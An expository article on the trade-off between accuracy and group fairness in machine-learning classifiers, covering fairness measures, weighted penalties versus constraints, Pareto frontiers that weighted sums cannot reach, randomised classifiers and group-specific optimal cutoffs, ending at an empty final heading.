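# Trading accuracy against fairness in machine learning: weighted penalties, constraints and Pareto frontiers, and how they fail

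## What is traded when a classifier is made fairer, and how can the problem be written down?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will not. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, written θ, until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as it can. This procedure ignores how the classifier treats men and women, or any other pair of groups, and the result often treats them differently. In Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census, 31% of men but only 11% of women are labelled "high income", and a classifier trained on it tends to favour men (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*). Deleting the column for sex helps little, because other columns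 carry much of the same information.

Developers can train a classifier for both accuracy and equal treatment of groups, but changes that reduce differences between groups often make its predictions less accurate. Researchers call this the fairness–accuracy trade-off. Its size depends heavily on the definition of fairness.

### The main loss and the fairness gap

The main loss is the quantity that training minimises to make predictions accurate. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy. If a person's true outcome is y (1 for repaying, 0 for not) and the model gives repayment a probability p, that person contributes

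$$-\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

and training minimises the average over everyone in the data. A forecast of 0.9 for someone who repays costs about 0.11; a forecast of 0.1 for the same person costs 2.30. The error rate, meaning the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions, is a different quantity, though lowering cross-entropy usually lowers it too.

The fairness gap is the difference between groups in some rate or loss, and a gap of zero means equal treatment by that measure. Three measures are common in the literature. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a positive decision, Y = 1 for a positive outcome, and S for the group (0 or 1).

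*Demographic parity* holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Its gap is

$$\big|\,P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)\,\big|.$$

*Equal opportunity* holds when the groups have the same true positive rate: among people who would repay, the same share gets the loan. Its gap is

$$\big|\,P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,S=0)\,\big|.$$

*Equalised odds* asks for this and also for equal false positive rates, so that people who would default get loans equally often in both groups:

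$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=0),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

That leaves two differences, and one can report the larger or the average.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they made two criticisms of demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. And when the groups differ in their outcomes, it rules out even a perfect predictor. On Adult, a perfect predictor would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, and if the two groups were equally large, closing that gap would require wrong decisions about at least a tenth of all people. The same predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised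 odds with no loss of accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues put prices on the difference. They took 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, and imagined a lender who profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Then they worked out the most profitable score cutoffs under each rule. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The scores and the lender were the same throughout, so the definition alone moved the cost of fairness from about 7% of profit to about 30%. (Profit is not accuracy, of course. For this lender a bad loan costs more than four times as much as a missed good one.)

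Gradient methods, which improve a model by following slopes, cannot train on these gaps directly. The acceptance rate estimated from data is the fraction of people in a group whose score exceeds the decision threshold. A tiny change in θ usually changes nobody's decision, so the slope of this fraction is zero and gives no direction for improvement. When somebody does cross the threshold, the fraction jumps. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) describes the same difficulty for any constraint on counts or proportions.

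The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the error rate or the gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, describe the standard construction, which replaces the yes-or-no step with a curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is how far a person's score is above the threshold. Someone with t = 0.1 then counts as 0.52 of an acceptance instead of a whole one. If t is first multiplied by 50, the same person counts as 0.99, which is much closer to the correct value of 1. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, instead compare the groups' average losses, because the loss is already continuous. Either way, the model trains on a substitute for the gap people care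 about, and reducing the substitute does not always reduce the gap.

### Comparing models on two objectives

Write L(θ) for the main loss and G(θ) for the fairness gap; smaller is better for both. A model θ′ *dominates* a model θ when

$$L(\theta')\le L(\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad G(\theta')\le G(\theta),$$

with at least one of the inequalities strict. A model is *Pareto-optimal* when no available model dominates it. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of values (L, G) that the Pareto-optimal models reach. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, who brought these terms from engineering and economics to fair neural networks, also define a weaker property: a model is weakly Pareto-optimal when no other model beats it on both objectives at once.

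As a running example, suppose a lender has only three classifiers to choose from, and let L be the error rate.

| Classifier | Error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.02 |

All three classifiers favour the same group. Classifier A gets 10% of applicants wrong and accepts the favoured group at a rate 20 percentage points above the other's, for example 60% against 40%. B has a smaller gap but a higher error rate, and C has the smallest gap and the highest error rate. None of them dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal.

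A fourth classifier with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.15 would be ruled out, because B is better on both counts. One with an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.25 would be weakly Pareto-optimal but still a poor choice, because A has the same error and a smaller gap. These definitions don't rank A, B and C against each other. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

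### Three ways to write the problem

The three formulations differ mainly in when that decision comes and what form it takes.

| Formulation | Problem | Choice before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | minimise L(θ) + λ G(θ) | the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 | one model |
| Constraint | minimise L(θ) subject to G(θ) ≤ ε | the violation threshold ε ≥ 0 | one model, if any meets the limit |
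| Frontier search | minimise the pair (L(θ), G(θ)) | none between the objectives | a set of models, none dominating another |

The weighted penalty is the most common of these in practice; Wei and Niethammer found that many popular methods minimise an error term plus λ times an unfairness term. λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in unfairness. With λ = 0.5, a fall of 0.02 in the unfairness term offsets a rise of 0.01 in the error term. Someone has to choose λ before seeing how accurate and fair the resulting model is, and there can be Pareto-optimal models that no value of λ selects.

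In the constrained form, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap and looks for the most accurate model within it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), a well-known example, minimizes error subject to the chosen fairness constraints. The threshold ε is in the same units as the gap, so for demographic parity ε = 0.05 means that acceptance rates may differ by at most five percentage points. (It is unrelated to the decision threshold, the score above which a person is accepted.) Kliachkin and colleagues repeat an argument for this form from earlier work by Cotter, that practitioners find it easier to specify one limit per goal than a set of weights whose right values may change with the dataset. A model that meets all the limits is feasible. If no available model does, the problem is infeasible, which cannot happen with a penalty.

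Frontier search returns a range of models, from accurate but unequal to equal but less accurate, and a person chooses one only after seeing them. Wei and Niethammer imagine a regulator, among others, making that choice. Frontier search needs more computation, since finding a whole set of models usually takes many training runs.

A developer can combine the forms. For example, the training problem of Khatti and colleagues can include a penalty on one measure and a hard limit on another.

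### Adjusting decisions after training

All three formulations change the training problem, which is called in-processing. One can also alter the data before training (pre-processing) or alter a trained model's decisions without changing the model (post-processing). The credit-score cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues are post-processing. For equal opportunity, they give each group its own cutoff, chosen so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because one cutoff per group generally cannot match two rates, so the rule may have to randomly accept some people who score between two cutoffs.

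Post-processing works on a model that somebody else trained, which is a large practical advantage. But it may require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that this is often infeasible.

In principle, a developer loses little by waiting until after training to make a classifier fairer. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered all possible decision rules, including those that use group membership. They proved that, for a broad class of fairness measures, the Pareto-optimal rules are group-specific cutoffs on the probability of a good outcome. This holds however the developer arrives at the rule. But finding the right cutoffs requires good estimates of those probabilities, so a developer with a poor model, or without access to group membership, may still have reason to change the training.

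Results in practice are mixed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of one standard cutoff-adjusting tool. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases that started with a demographic parity gap above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. The five failures among the large gaps each reversed when Narla either ignored very small groups or fitted the cutoffs on held-out data, so the problem was partly one of measurement.

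### Must there be a trade-off?

By definition, reducing a Pareto-optimal model's fairness gap means increasing its loss, unless one model is best on both objectives and the frontier is a single point. The definition doesn't determine how steep the frontier is or whether the models people actually use are close to it.

Methods for reducing bias often lower a classifier's predictive performance. Chen and colleagues tried 17 of them on eight prediction tasks and found that performance fell significantly in 53% of the scenarios, or between 42% and 66% depending on the performance metric. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of scenarios, and in 25% both fairness and performance got worse.

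In some cases, however, fairness has required almost no loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a fixed number of cases, including mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas and support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. Before any adjustment, the true positive rate could be 50% higher for one group than for another, and in the student programme the disparity reached 250%. Using a separate cutoff for each group greatly reduced these disparities, while precision (the share of selected cases that really had the need) changed by no more than one percentage point. A plausible reason is that the adjustment only swaps cases near the cutoff, which have similar scores. The result concerns true positive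 rates in programmes that hand out help, and should not be assumed to hold for demographic parity in lending.

Adding information can also improve both accuracy and fairness. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied US property tax, where assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. The models here predict prices, not classes, and fairness means that the tax is proportional to value. Giving a simple model more features of each property changed accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Because simple models may be far below the frontier, the researchers also ran a harder test, adding Census data on neighbourhoods to the assessments already in use. Most counties showed no significant change, but 229 of the 238 that did improved on both. Smith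 and colleagues grant that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the frontier. The frontier may still be steep, but the results show that many assessors are not on it and that new data can change which models are available.

The way studies measure accuracy is itself open to question. If the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, a model loses measured accuracy whenever it departs from that discrimination. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) calls the trade-off tautological in such cases, because it sets fairness against past unfairness.

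*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), by Blum and Stangl, states the doubt mathematically. It considers data in which some positive outcomes in one group are wrongly recorded as negative, at random. The remaining recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones, so a classifier with equal true positive rates in reality also has equal true positive rates on the corrupted data. Under certain conditions, training on the corrupted data with an equal opportunity constraint then recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes, so the constraint improves real accuracy. Equalised odds fails in this setting because the mislabelled people count as false positives, which distorts the false positive rate. Demographic parity is also inadequate. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to arbitrary data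 distributions, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust.

That proviso is hard to check, since a developer rarely has the true outcomes to compare with the biased ones. Defrance and colleagues found a dataset with both, which records people's guesses about how 856 students would do at school and how the students actually did.

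## Which trade-offs can a fixed fairness penalty never reach?

Some Pareto-optimal models do not minimize L + λG for any value of λ, so tuning λ will never produce them. Classifier B in the running example is one of these models.

### A sliding line

Draw each available model as a point, with its main loss L on the horizontal axis and its fairness gap G on the vertical axis. Together the points form the attainable set, and better models lie further towards the bottom left. For a given λ, all points with the same total c lie on the straight line

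$$L+\lambda G=c,$$

which has slope −1/λ. A smaller c gives a parallel line closer to the bottom-left corner. So minimising the total amounts to placing the line below and to the left of every model, then sliding it up and to the right, without turning it, until it touches the attainable set. The model at the point of contact is the solution. If the line touches several models at once, they tie.

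The weight sets the tilt of the line. When λ is small, the line is nearly vertical and first touches the most accurate model; when λ is large, it is nearly horizontal and first touches the model with the smallest gap. If the frontier bulges towards the bottom-left corner, intermediate weights make the line touch points between these two. But if part of the frontier is dented, the line touches models on either side of the dent before it can reach the ones inside. Pareto-optimal points inside the dent are *unsupported*. *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) defines a point as supported if a weighted sum can obtain it.

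For the lender's three classifiers, the totals are 0.10 + 0.20λ for A, 0.14 + 0.12λ for B and 0.16 + 0.02λ for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.152 | 0.162 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.164 | A |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 | A and C tie |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.170 | C |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.180 | C |

A wins for every λ below 1/3 and C for every λ above it. B beats A only when λ is greater than 0.5 and beats C only when λ is less than 0.2, so B doesn't win for any λ. In the drawing, the line through A and C has slope −3 and passes through an error of about 0.127 at B's gap of 0.12. B's error is 0.14, which is higher than the line's error at the same gap. B would need an error below about 0.127 to win for some λ.

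A developer who raises λ in small steps would see the gap stay at 0.20 and then drop to 0.02. Trying more weights close to 1/3 would not produce a gap between those two values.

The constrained problem can reach any Pareto-optimal model, including B. If the lender allows a gap of at most 0.15, A is excluded, and B is the solution because it is more accurate than C. In general, setting ε to a Pareto-optimal model's own gap makes that model a solution, because any model within the limit that had a lower loss would dominate it.

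### What a weighted sum does guarantee

A weighted sum with positive weights never returns a dominated model. Suppose θ* minimises L + λG for some λ > 0, and suppose another model θ′ dominates it. Then L(θ′) ≤ L(θ*) and G(θ′) ≤ G(θ*), with at least one inequality strict. Multiplying the second by λ and adding the two gives

$$L(\theta')+\lambda G(\theta')<L(\theta^*)+\lambda G(\theta^*),$$

which contradicts the assumption that θ* has the lowest total. So θ* is Pareto-optimal.

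Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give this proof for any number of objectives. They allow some weights to be zero, but the strict inequality can then fail, as the lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* explain. With λ = 0, a classifier that is as accurate as A but has a larger gap ties with A, even though A dominates it.

The proof also assumes that training finds the true minimum. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)* that this is hard to ensure when the objectives are not convex, as is usually the case for neural networks. A network that reaches only a local minimum may well be dominated.

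The converse question is whether every Pareto-optimal model minimises some weighted sum. B shows that the answer can be no. It is yes when the frontier is convex, which Emmerich and Deutz define as follows: take the frontier together with every point that is equal or worse on both objectives, and check that the straight segment between any two points of this region stays inside it. Every point on such a frontier then has a line that touches it without cutting into the region, and the slope of that line gives the weights. (At the two ends of the frontier, one of the weights may have to be zero.)

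Convex objectives are enough to produce a convex frontier. If L is convex, a model whose parameters are the average of two others has a loss no higher than the average of their losses:

$$L\big(\tfrac12\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2\big)\le\tfrac12L(\theta_1)+\tfrac12L(\theta_2).$$

If G is also convex, then averaging the parameters of any two models gives a third model that scores at least as well on both objectives as the average of the two, so the frontier cannot have a dent. The averaged parameters must themselves be allowed, so the set of allowed parameters must also be convex.

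Fair training rarely meets these conditions. Cross-entropy is convex for logistic regression, but a fairness gap built from sigmoids generally is not, and for a neural network even the main loss is not convex. Non-convex objectives can still have a convex frontier, so a developer without convexity has no guarantee that a weighted sum can reach every trade-off, though it may still do so. Singh and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the weighted sum, which they call common in the fairness literature, is viable only when the functions and constraints are convex. Whether real fairness–accuracy frontiers are convex is an empirical question.

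### An example in one dimension

A weighted sum can also miss models when there is a continuous range of them, not just three as in the example of A, B and C. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where it misses all but two. They adapted it from Korshunova and Degrave's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*

The model has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2. The problem is

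$$\min_{x\in[0,\pi/2]}\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sin x\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

Here cos x stands for the main loss and sin x for the fairness gap. As x grows from 0 to π/2, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the gap rises from 0 to 1, so every x in this range is Pareto-optimal. The frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the bottom-left corner, so it is concave along its whole length.

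In the constrained problem, the gap increases with x, so the limit allows every x up to arcsin ε. The loss decreases with x, so the best choice is the largest x allowed, x* = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.6, for example, x* is about 0.64, the gap is exactly 0.6 and the loss is 0.8.

With a fixed penalty, one minimises

$$P_\lambda(x)=\cos x+\lambda\sin x.$$

The total's second derivative is −cos x − λ sin x, which is negative everywhere between the endpoints. The curve is therefore concave, and its minimum is at an endpoint. The total is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. For λ < 1 the minimiser is π/2, where the gap is 1, which breaks the limit. For λ > 1 the minimiser is 0, where there is no gap but the loss is as high as possible. At λ = 1 the two endpoints tie, and no weight makes a point between them the minimiser.

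One might hope to do better by working out the correct weight in advance. The theory of constrained optimisation attaches a number to each constraint, the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best loss would improve if the limit were slightly relaxed. Setting the derivative of cos x + λ(sin x − ε) to zero at x* gives

$$-\sin x^*+\lambda^*\cos x^*=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda^*=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}.$$

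For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.75. Using it as a fixed penalty weight gives a total of 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at x*, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. The multiplier makes the slope of the total zero at x*, but x* is the maximum on the interval, not the minimum. With ε = 0.8 the multiplier is 4/3 and the penalised solution moves from x = π/2 to x = 0, where the loss is 1, although a loss of 0.6 was available within the limit.

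In a convex problem, the same substitution would work. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the multiplier again makes the slope zero at the constrained solution. A convex function has zero slope only at its minimum, so that solution is also a minimiser of the penalised problem.

In the cosine example, the outcome of gradient descent depends on the starting point as well as the weight. With λ = 0.75, training that starts to the left of x* ends at 0, and training that starts to the right ends at π/2. In a follow-up post, Korshunova describes the same trouble with a λ found by solving for the multiplier, where some of the solutions violated the hard limit because the losses were still in a linear trade-off. Ramirez and colleagues reach x* by adjusting the multiplier during training, if they damp the adjustments.

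A developer cannot easily check for this problem beforehand. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking whether the frontier is dented near a given limit requires knowing the frontier there, which means having already solved the constrained problem.

### From engineering to fair classifiers

A linearly weighted sum of objectives can miss Pareto-optimal points when the attainable region is not convex. Engineers knew this long before researchers applied weighted sums to fair classifiers. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) treats it as a known fact. The standard reference, Das and Dennis's *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (1997), also calls it well known and gives a geometrical argument for it.

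They also examined a drawback that affects convex frontiers. Evenly spaced weights usually fail to give evenly spaced models, because a weight corresponds to the frontier's slope, not to a position on it. Suppose the smallest attainable gap at error L is 100/L, with both in percentage points. This frontier is convex, and minimising L + 100λ/L gives L = 10√λ. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then yield errors of about 10, 14, 17 and 20 points, and no model with an error below 10 points. Getting errors of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points requires weights of 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. An empty stretch in a sweep over λ is therefore weak evidence of a dent. Intermediate weights would fill the stretch here, but they never would in the lender's example.

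Whether a point is unsupported also depends on how one measures the objectives. The 1996 note considers generalised weighted criteria that avoid the defect. One can try this on the lender's classifiers by squaring both objectives before adding them. With λ = 0.4, the totals L² + λG² are 0.0260 for A, 0.0254 for B and 0.0258 for C, so B is selected. Other weights still select A and C. This agrees with a result of Neussel and Stein, who showed, under a differentiability assumption, that strictly increasing and convex changes to each objective preserve both Pareto-optimality and supportedness. Squaring does not always work, though. If B's error were 0.142 instead of 0.14, no λ would select it. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest of the weighted objectives instead of their sum, can reach points in any dent in the frontier.

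Wei and Niethammer applied this criticism to fair machine learning, arguing that almost all methods that intervene during training use a weighted sum and so inherit its limitations. When the Pareto frontier is non-convex, such a method may find only models that strongly favour either accuracy or fairness.

The argument is sound for methods that fix λ and train, but Wei and Niethammer apply it too widely. They list the work of Hardt and colleagues as a penalty method, but it adjusts a finished model with group-specific cutoffs and uses no penalty. They also say that *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* adds fairness as a penalty term, but it minimises error subject to constraints. A constrained method may use a weighted sum at each step, but the weight changes during training, and the cosine example shows that this can determine whether the method reaches a solution.

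### Networks that learn several tasks

Textbook drawings of dented frontiers are usually hypothetical. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues studied when dents arise in an actual class of models, multi-task networks, which make several predictions from the same input. They asked whether every Pareto-optimal trade-off can be reached with some choice of weights on the task losses.

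Their networks are about as simple as such networks can be. A shared layer reduces the input to q numbers, and the prediction for each of the k tasks is its own linear combination of those numbers. Each task's loss is the squared error. The training problem is still not convex, because it multiplies the shared layer's parameters by each task's parameters.

If q is at least k, the network has enough capacity for every task to reach its lowest loss at the same time. The frontier is then a single point, and minimising the weighted sum of losses reaches it with any positive weights. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for capacity. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extreme cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

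With q = 1, the shared layer amounts to choosing a direction s, a vector of length 1. Let ŷᵢ be the best linear prediction for task i alone. The choice of s then lowers the loss of task i by

$$\langle \hat y_i,s\rangle^2.$$

Before squaring, the values for the k tasks form the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring removes the signs, which folds this surface into a union of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. There can be a valley where these surfaces meet. From a point in the valley, moving along each surface improves the weighted total, but in a different direction, so the point never has the best total. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement". In their three-task example, three surfaces meet at a point where performance is balanced across the tasks, and no choice of weights reaches it.

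For q = 1, they also found that weights can reach every trade-off if the signs of some of the ŷᵢ can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions about the frontier, this condition is also necessary. For q = k − 1, the same kind of condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the ŷᵢ. Both conditions become harder to meet as tasks are added. If the ŷᵢ are independent random draws from a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability of meeting the q = 1 condition shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

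With only two tasks, though, the test always succeeds, because flipping one sign removes a negative correlation. The theorem therefore gives no example of a dent between two objectives, such as a main loss and a single fairness gap. It doesn't rule out a dent there either, because a fairness gap isn't a regression task. The closer parallel is a developer who weighs three or more losses against one another, such as the losses of several groups. Even that parallel is loose, because all tasks in these networks share the same inputs, while different groups consist of different people.

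Hu and colleagues then tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot's arms. They chose three torques that fail the test and trained networks with q = 1 under 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the frontier and along parts of its edges, where the network does well on one or two of the three tasks, and left a large area in the centre empty. Two algorithms designed for several objectives, MGDA and MGDA-UB, found solutions there.

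Hu and colleagues consider another way around the problem, which is to choose one of two trained networks at random for each input. The expected loss on every task is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses, so such mixtures fill in the dents in the frontier, and weighted sums can reach all of the new frontier.

Weighted sums have done better in experiments on larger networks. Hu and colleagues cite work by Xin, Kurin and others in which weighted sums with well-chosen settings matched or beat the specialised algorithms. They do not dispute those findings but point out that the theory offered for them assumes convexity, so it cannot explain results on modern neural networks. Spare capacity may partly explain the results, since the tasks no longer conflict in a wide enough network, linear or not. Extra capacity would not remove the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity,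 because even a perfect predictor violates parity when the groups' outcomes differ.

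## Does the fairness–accuracy frontier really have dents?

Classifier B lies in a dent because the lender has only three classifiers. If the lender may also choose between them randomly, the dent disappears. It also disappears without random choice if the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and can set any cutoffs. Dents come from restrictions on the available models, so their practical importance depends on how restricted real models are.

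### Mixing two classifiers

A randomised classifier draws one of several classifiers at random for each decision. Suppose the lender draws A with probability 0.72 and C with probability 0.28. The expected error and gap are

$$0.72\times0.10+0.28\times0.16\approx0.117,\qquad 0.72\times0.20+0.28\times0.02\approx0.15.$$

B has an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.12, so this mixture beats B on error but not on the gap. Drawing A five times in nine, and C otherwise, matches B's gap with a lower error of about 0.127. The mixtures of A and C fill the straight line between their two points, and B is on the higher-error side of that line.

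The gap averages in this way because acceptance rates do. Suppose A accepts 60% of the favoured group and 40% of the other, while C accepts 51% and 49%. The mixture accepts about 57.5% and 42.5%, a gap of 15 percentage points. True positive and false positive rates average too, because the number of people who would repay or default doesn't depend on the classifier. For all these rates, the mixture's signed gap (one group's rate minus the other's, keeping any minus sign) is the weighted average of the two classifiers' signed gaps.

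A mixture's absolute gap can be smaller than the weighted average of its two classifiers' gaps if they favour different groups. If C's gap of 0.02 favoured the other group, the first mixture would have a gap of 0.138, and drawing A with probability 1/11 would eliminate the gap. So a mixture of two classifiers always does at least as well as the straight line between them, and the frontier over all randomised classifiers is convex.

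Some fairness measures do not average. One is the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, which a well-known American hiring guideline uses. Menon and Williamson (2017) proved in *The cost of fairness in classification* that the frontier is convex for measures such as the difference in acceptance rates, but they caution that the proof does not cover the ratio. The argument also does not cover a gap in precision, because precision is calculated by dividing by the number of people accepted, which changes with the classifier.

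Randomising can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to fairness. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size. All members of the advantaged group look identical to the classifier, and three quarters of them have positive outcomes. Half of the disadvantaged group looks the same as the advantaged group, and half of the people in that half have positive outcomes. The rest of the disadvantaged group looks different, and none of them have positive outcomes.

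A deterministic classifier must accept all of the advantaged group or none of it. Demographic parity then forces the same choice for the disadvantaged group, and the error is 1/2 either way. A randomised classifier can accept a random half of the advantaged group and the more promising half of the disadvantaged group, for an error of 3/8. The lowest error without any fairness requirement is 1/4, so randomising halves the error that parity adds, from 1/4 to 1/8.

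However, a penalty weight cannot set the proportions of a mixture. At λ = 1/3, A and C tie, and so do all their mixtures. No other weight selects a mixture. Something else, such as a limit on the gap, has to set the proportions, and some constrained methods find them during training.

### Is a lottery fair?

The main objection to randomised classifiers is that they treat people who are alike differently. Under the first mixture, an applicant whom A accepts and C rejects has a 72% chance of a loan, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge that the same person may also get different decisions on different occasions. A lender could draw a classifier once per person and keep the result, but two identical applicants could still draw different classifiers.

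*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that a lottery may change decisions for people who are just unlucky, rather than for those about whom the classifier is most uncertain. This objection is strong against methods that overturn a classifier's decisions at random, but weaker against a mixture of A and C, where only applicants on whom the two classifiers disagree face a lottery.

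A fixed cutoff also treats similar people differently. With a cutoff of 0.5, someone who scores 0.501 is accepted and someone who scores 0.499 is rejected. Choosing the cutoff at random can reduce this difference. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) describes a rule that draws it uniformly between 0 and 1, so an applicant with a score of 0.70 has a 70% chance of acceptance and one with 0.69 has a 69% chance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses random cutoffs to treat similar people similarly, and looks for the distribution of cutoffs with the lowest error.

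The mixture of A and C does not achieve this. An applicant's chance of a loan still jumps by 72 percentage points where A changes its decision and by 28 points where C does. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* proves that any finite set of deterministic classifiers produces some unfairness of this kind, unless each of them treats everyone the same.

Some applications may not allow randomised classifiers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that replacing a randomised classifier with a deterministic one may reduce accuracy or slightly exceed the fairness limit. These effects should be small for the paper's post-processing method, because its randomised classifier is already nearly deterministic. The theory of the best possible classifier explains why so little randomness can be enough.

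### The best possible classifier

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying, η, and may use group membership in its decisions. Let π₁ and π₀ be the two groups' shares of all applicants, with group 1 the favoured group. The lender wants to minimise the error rate plus λ times the signed demographic parity gap.

Each applicant can be considered separately. Accepting someone is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η, so accepting instead of rejecting changes the expected error by 1 − 2η. It also changes the signed gap, by +1/π₁ for a member of group 1 and by −1/π₀ for a member of group 0. (All these quantities are per applicant; one person counts for more in a smaller group.) The lender should accept whenever the total change is negative:

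$$1-2\eta+\frac{\lambda}{\pi_1}<0\ \ \text{(group 1)},\qquad 1-2\eta-\frac{\lambda}{\pi_0}<0\ \ \text{(group 0)}.$$

Solving for η gives a cutoff for each group:

$$\eta>\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_1}\ \ \text{(group 1)},\qquad \eta>\frac12-\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_0}\ \ \text{(group 0)}.$$

When λ = 0, both cutoffs are one half. As λ grows, the cutoff rises for the favoured group and falls for the other, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further.

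This result goes back to Menon and Williamson, who knew of no earlier derivation for partial fairness. They also solved the case where the classifier cannot see group membership. The correction then varies from person to person, depending on how likely the person's other features make it that they belong to the favoured group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, generalised the formula to any gap that averages under mixing. (One of their corollaries omits the 2 in the denominators above, but their main theorem has it.)

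Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of applicants and its repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Group 0 makes up 40%, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8.

| λ | Cutoff, group 1 | Cutoff, group 0 | Acceptance rates | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.2875 |
| 0.048 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 57.5% and 45% | 0.125 | 0.2905 |
| 0.096 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 52.5% and 52.5% | 0 | 0.2995 |

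Closing the first half of the gap adds 0.003 to the error, and closing the second half adds 0.009. The first decisions to change are borderline, so changing them adds little error, while changing the later, clearer ones adds more. The frontier is therefore convex, and each trade-off on it has its own penalty weight. At weights above 0.096, the signed gap is negative, so the rule favours group 0. Penalising the absolute gap instead would keep it at zero.

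The lender doesn't need a lottery here, because the probabilities are spread continuously. A slightly higher cutoff gives a slightly lower acceptance rate, so the lender can reach any rate it wants. But in Agarwal and Deshpande's example, everyone in the advantaged group has the same probability, 0.75, so a cutoff accepts all of them or none. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal rule may then have to randomise, but only among people exactly at the cutoff.

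### Which weights are enough?

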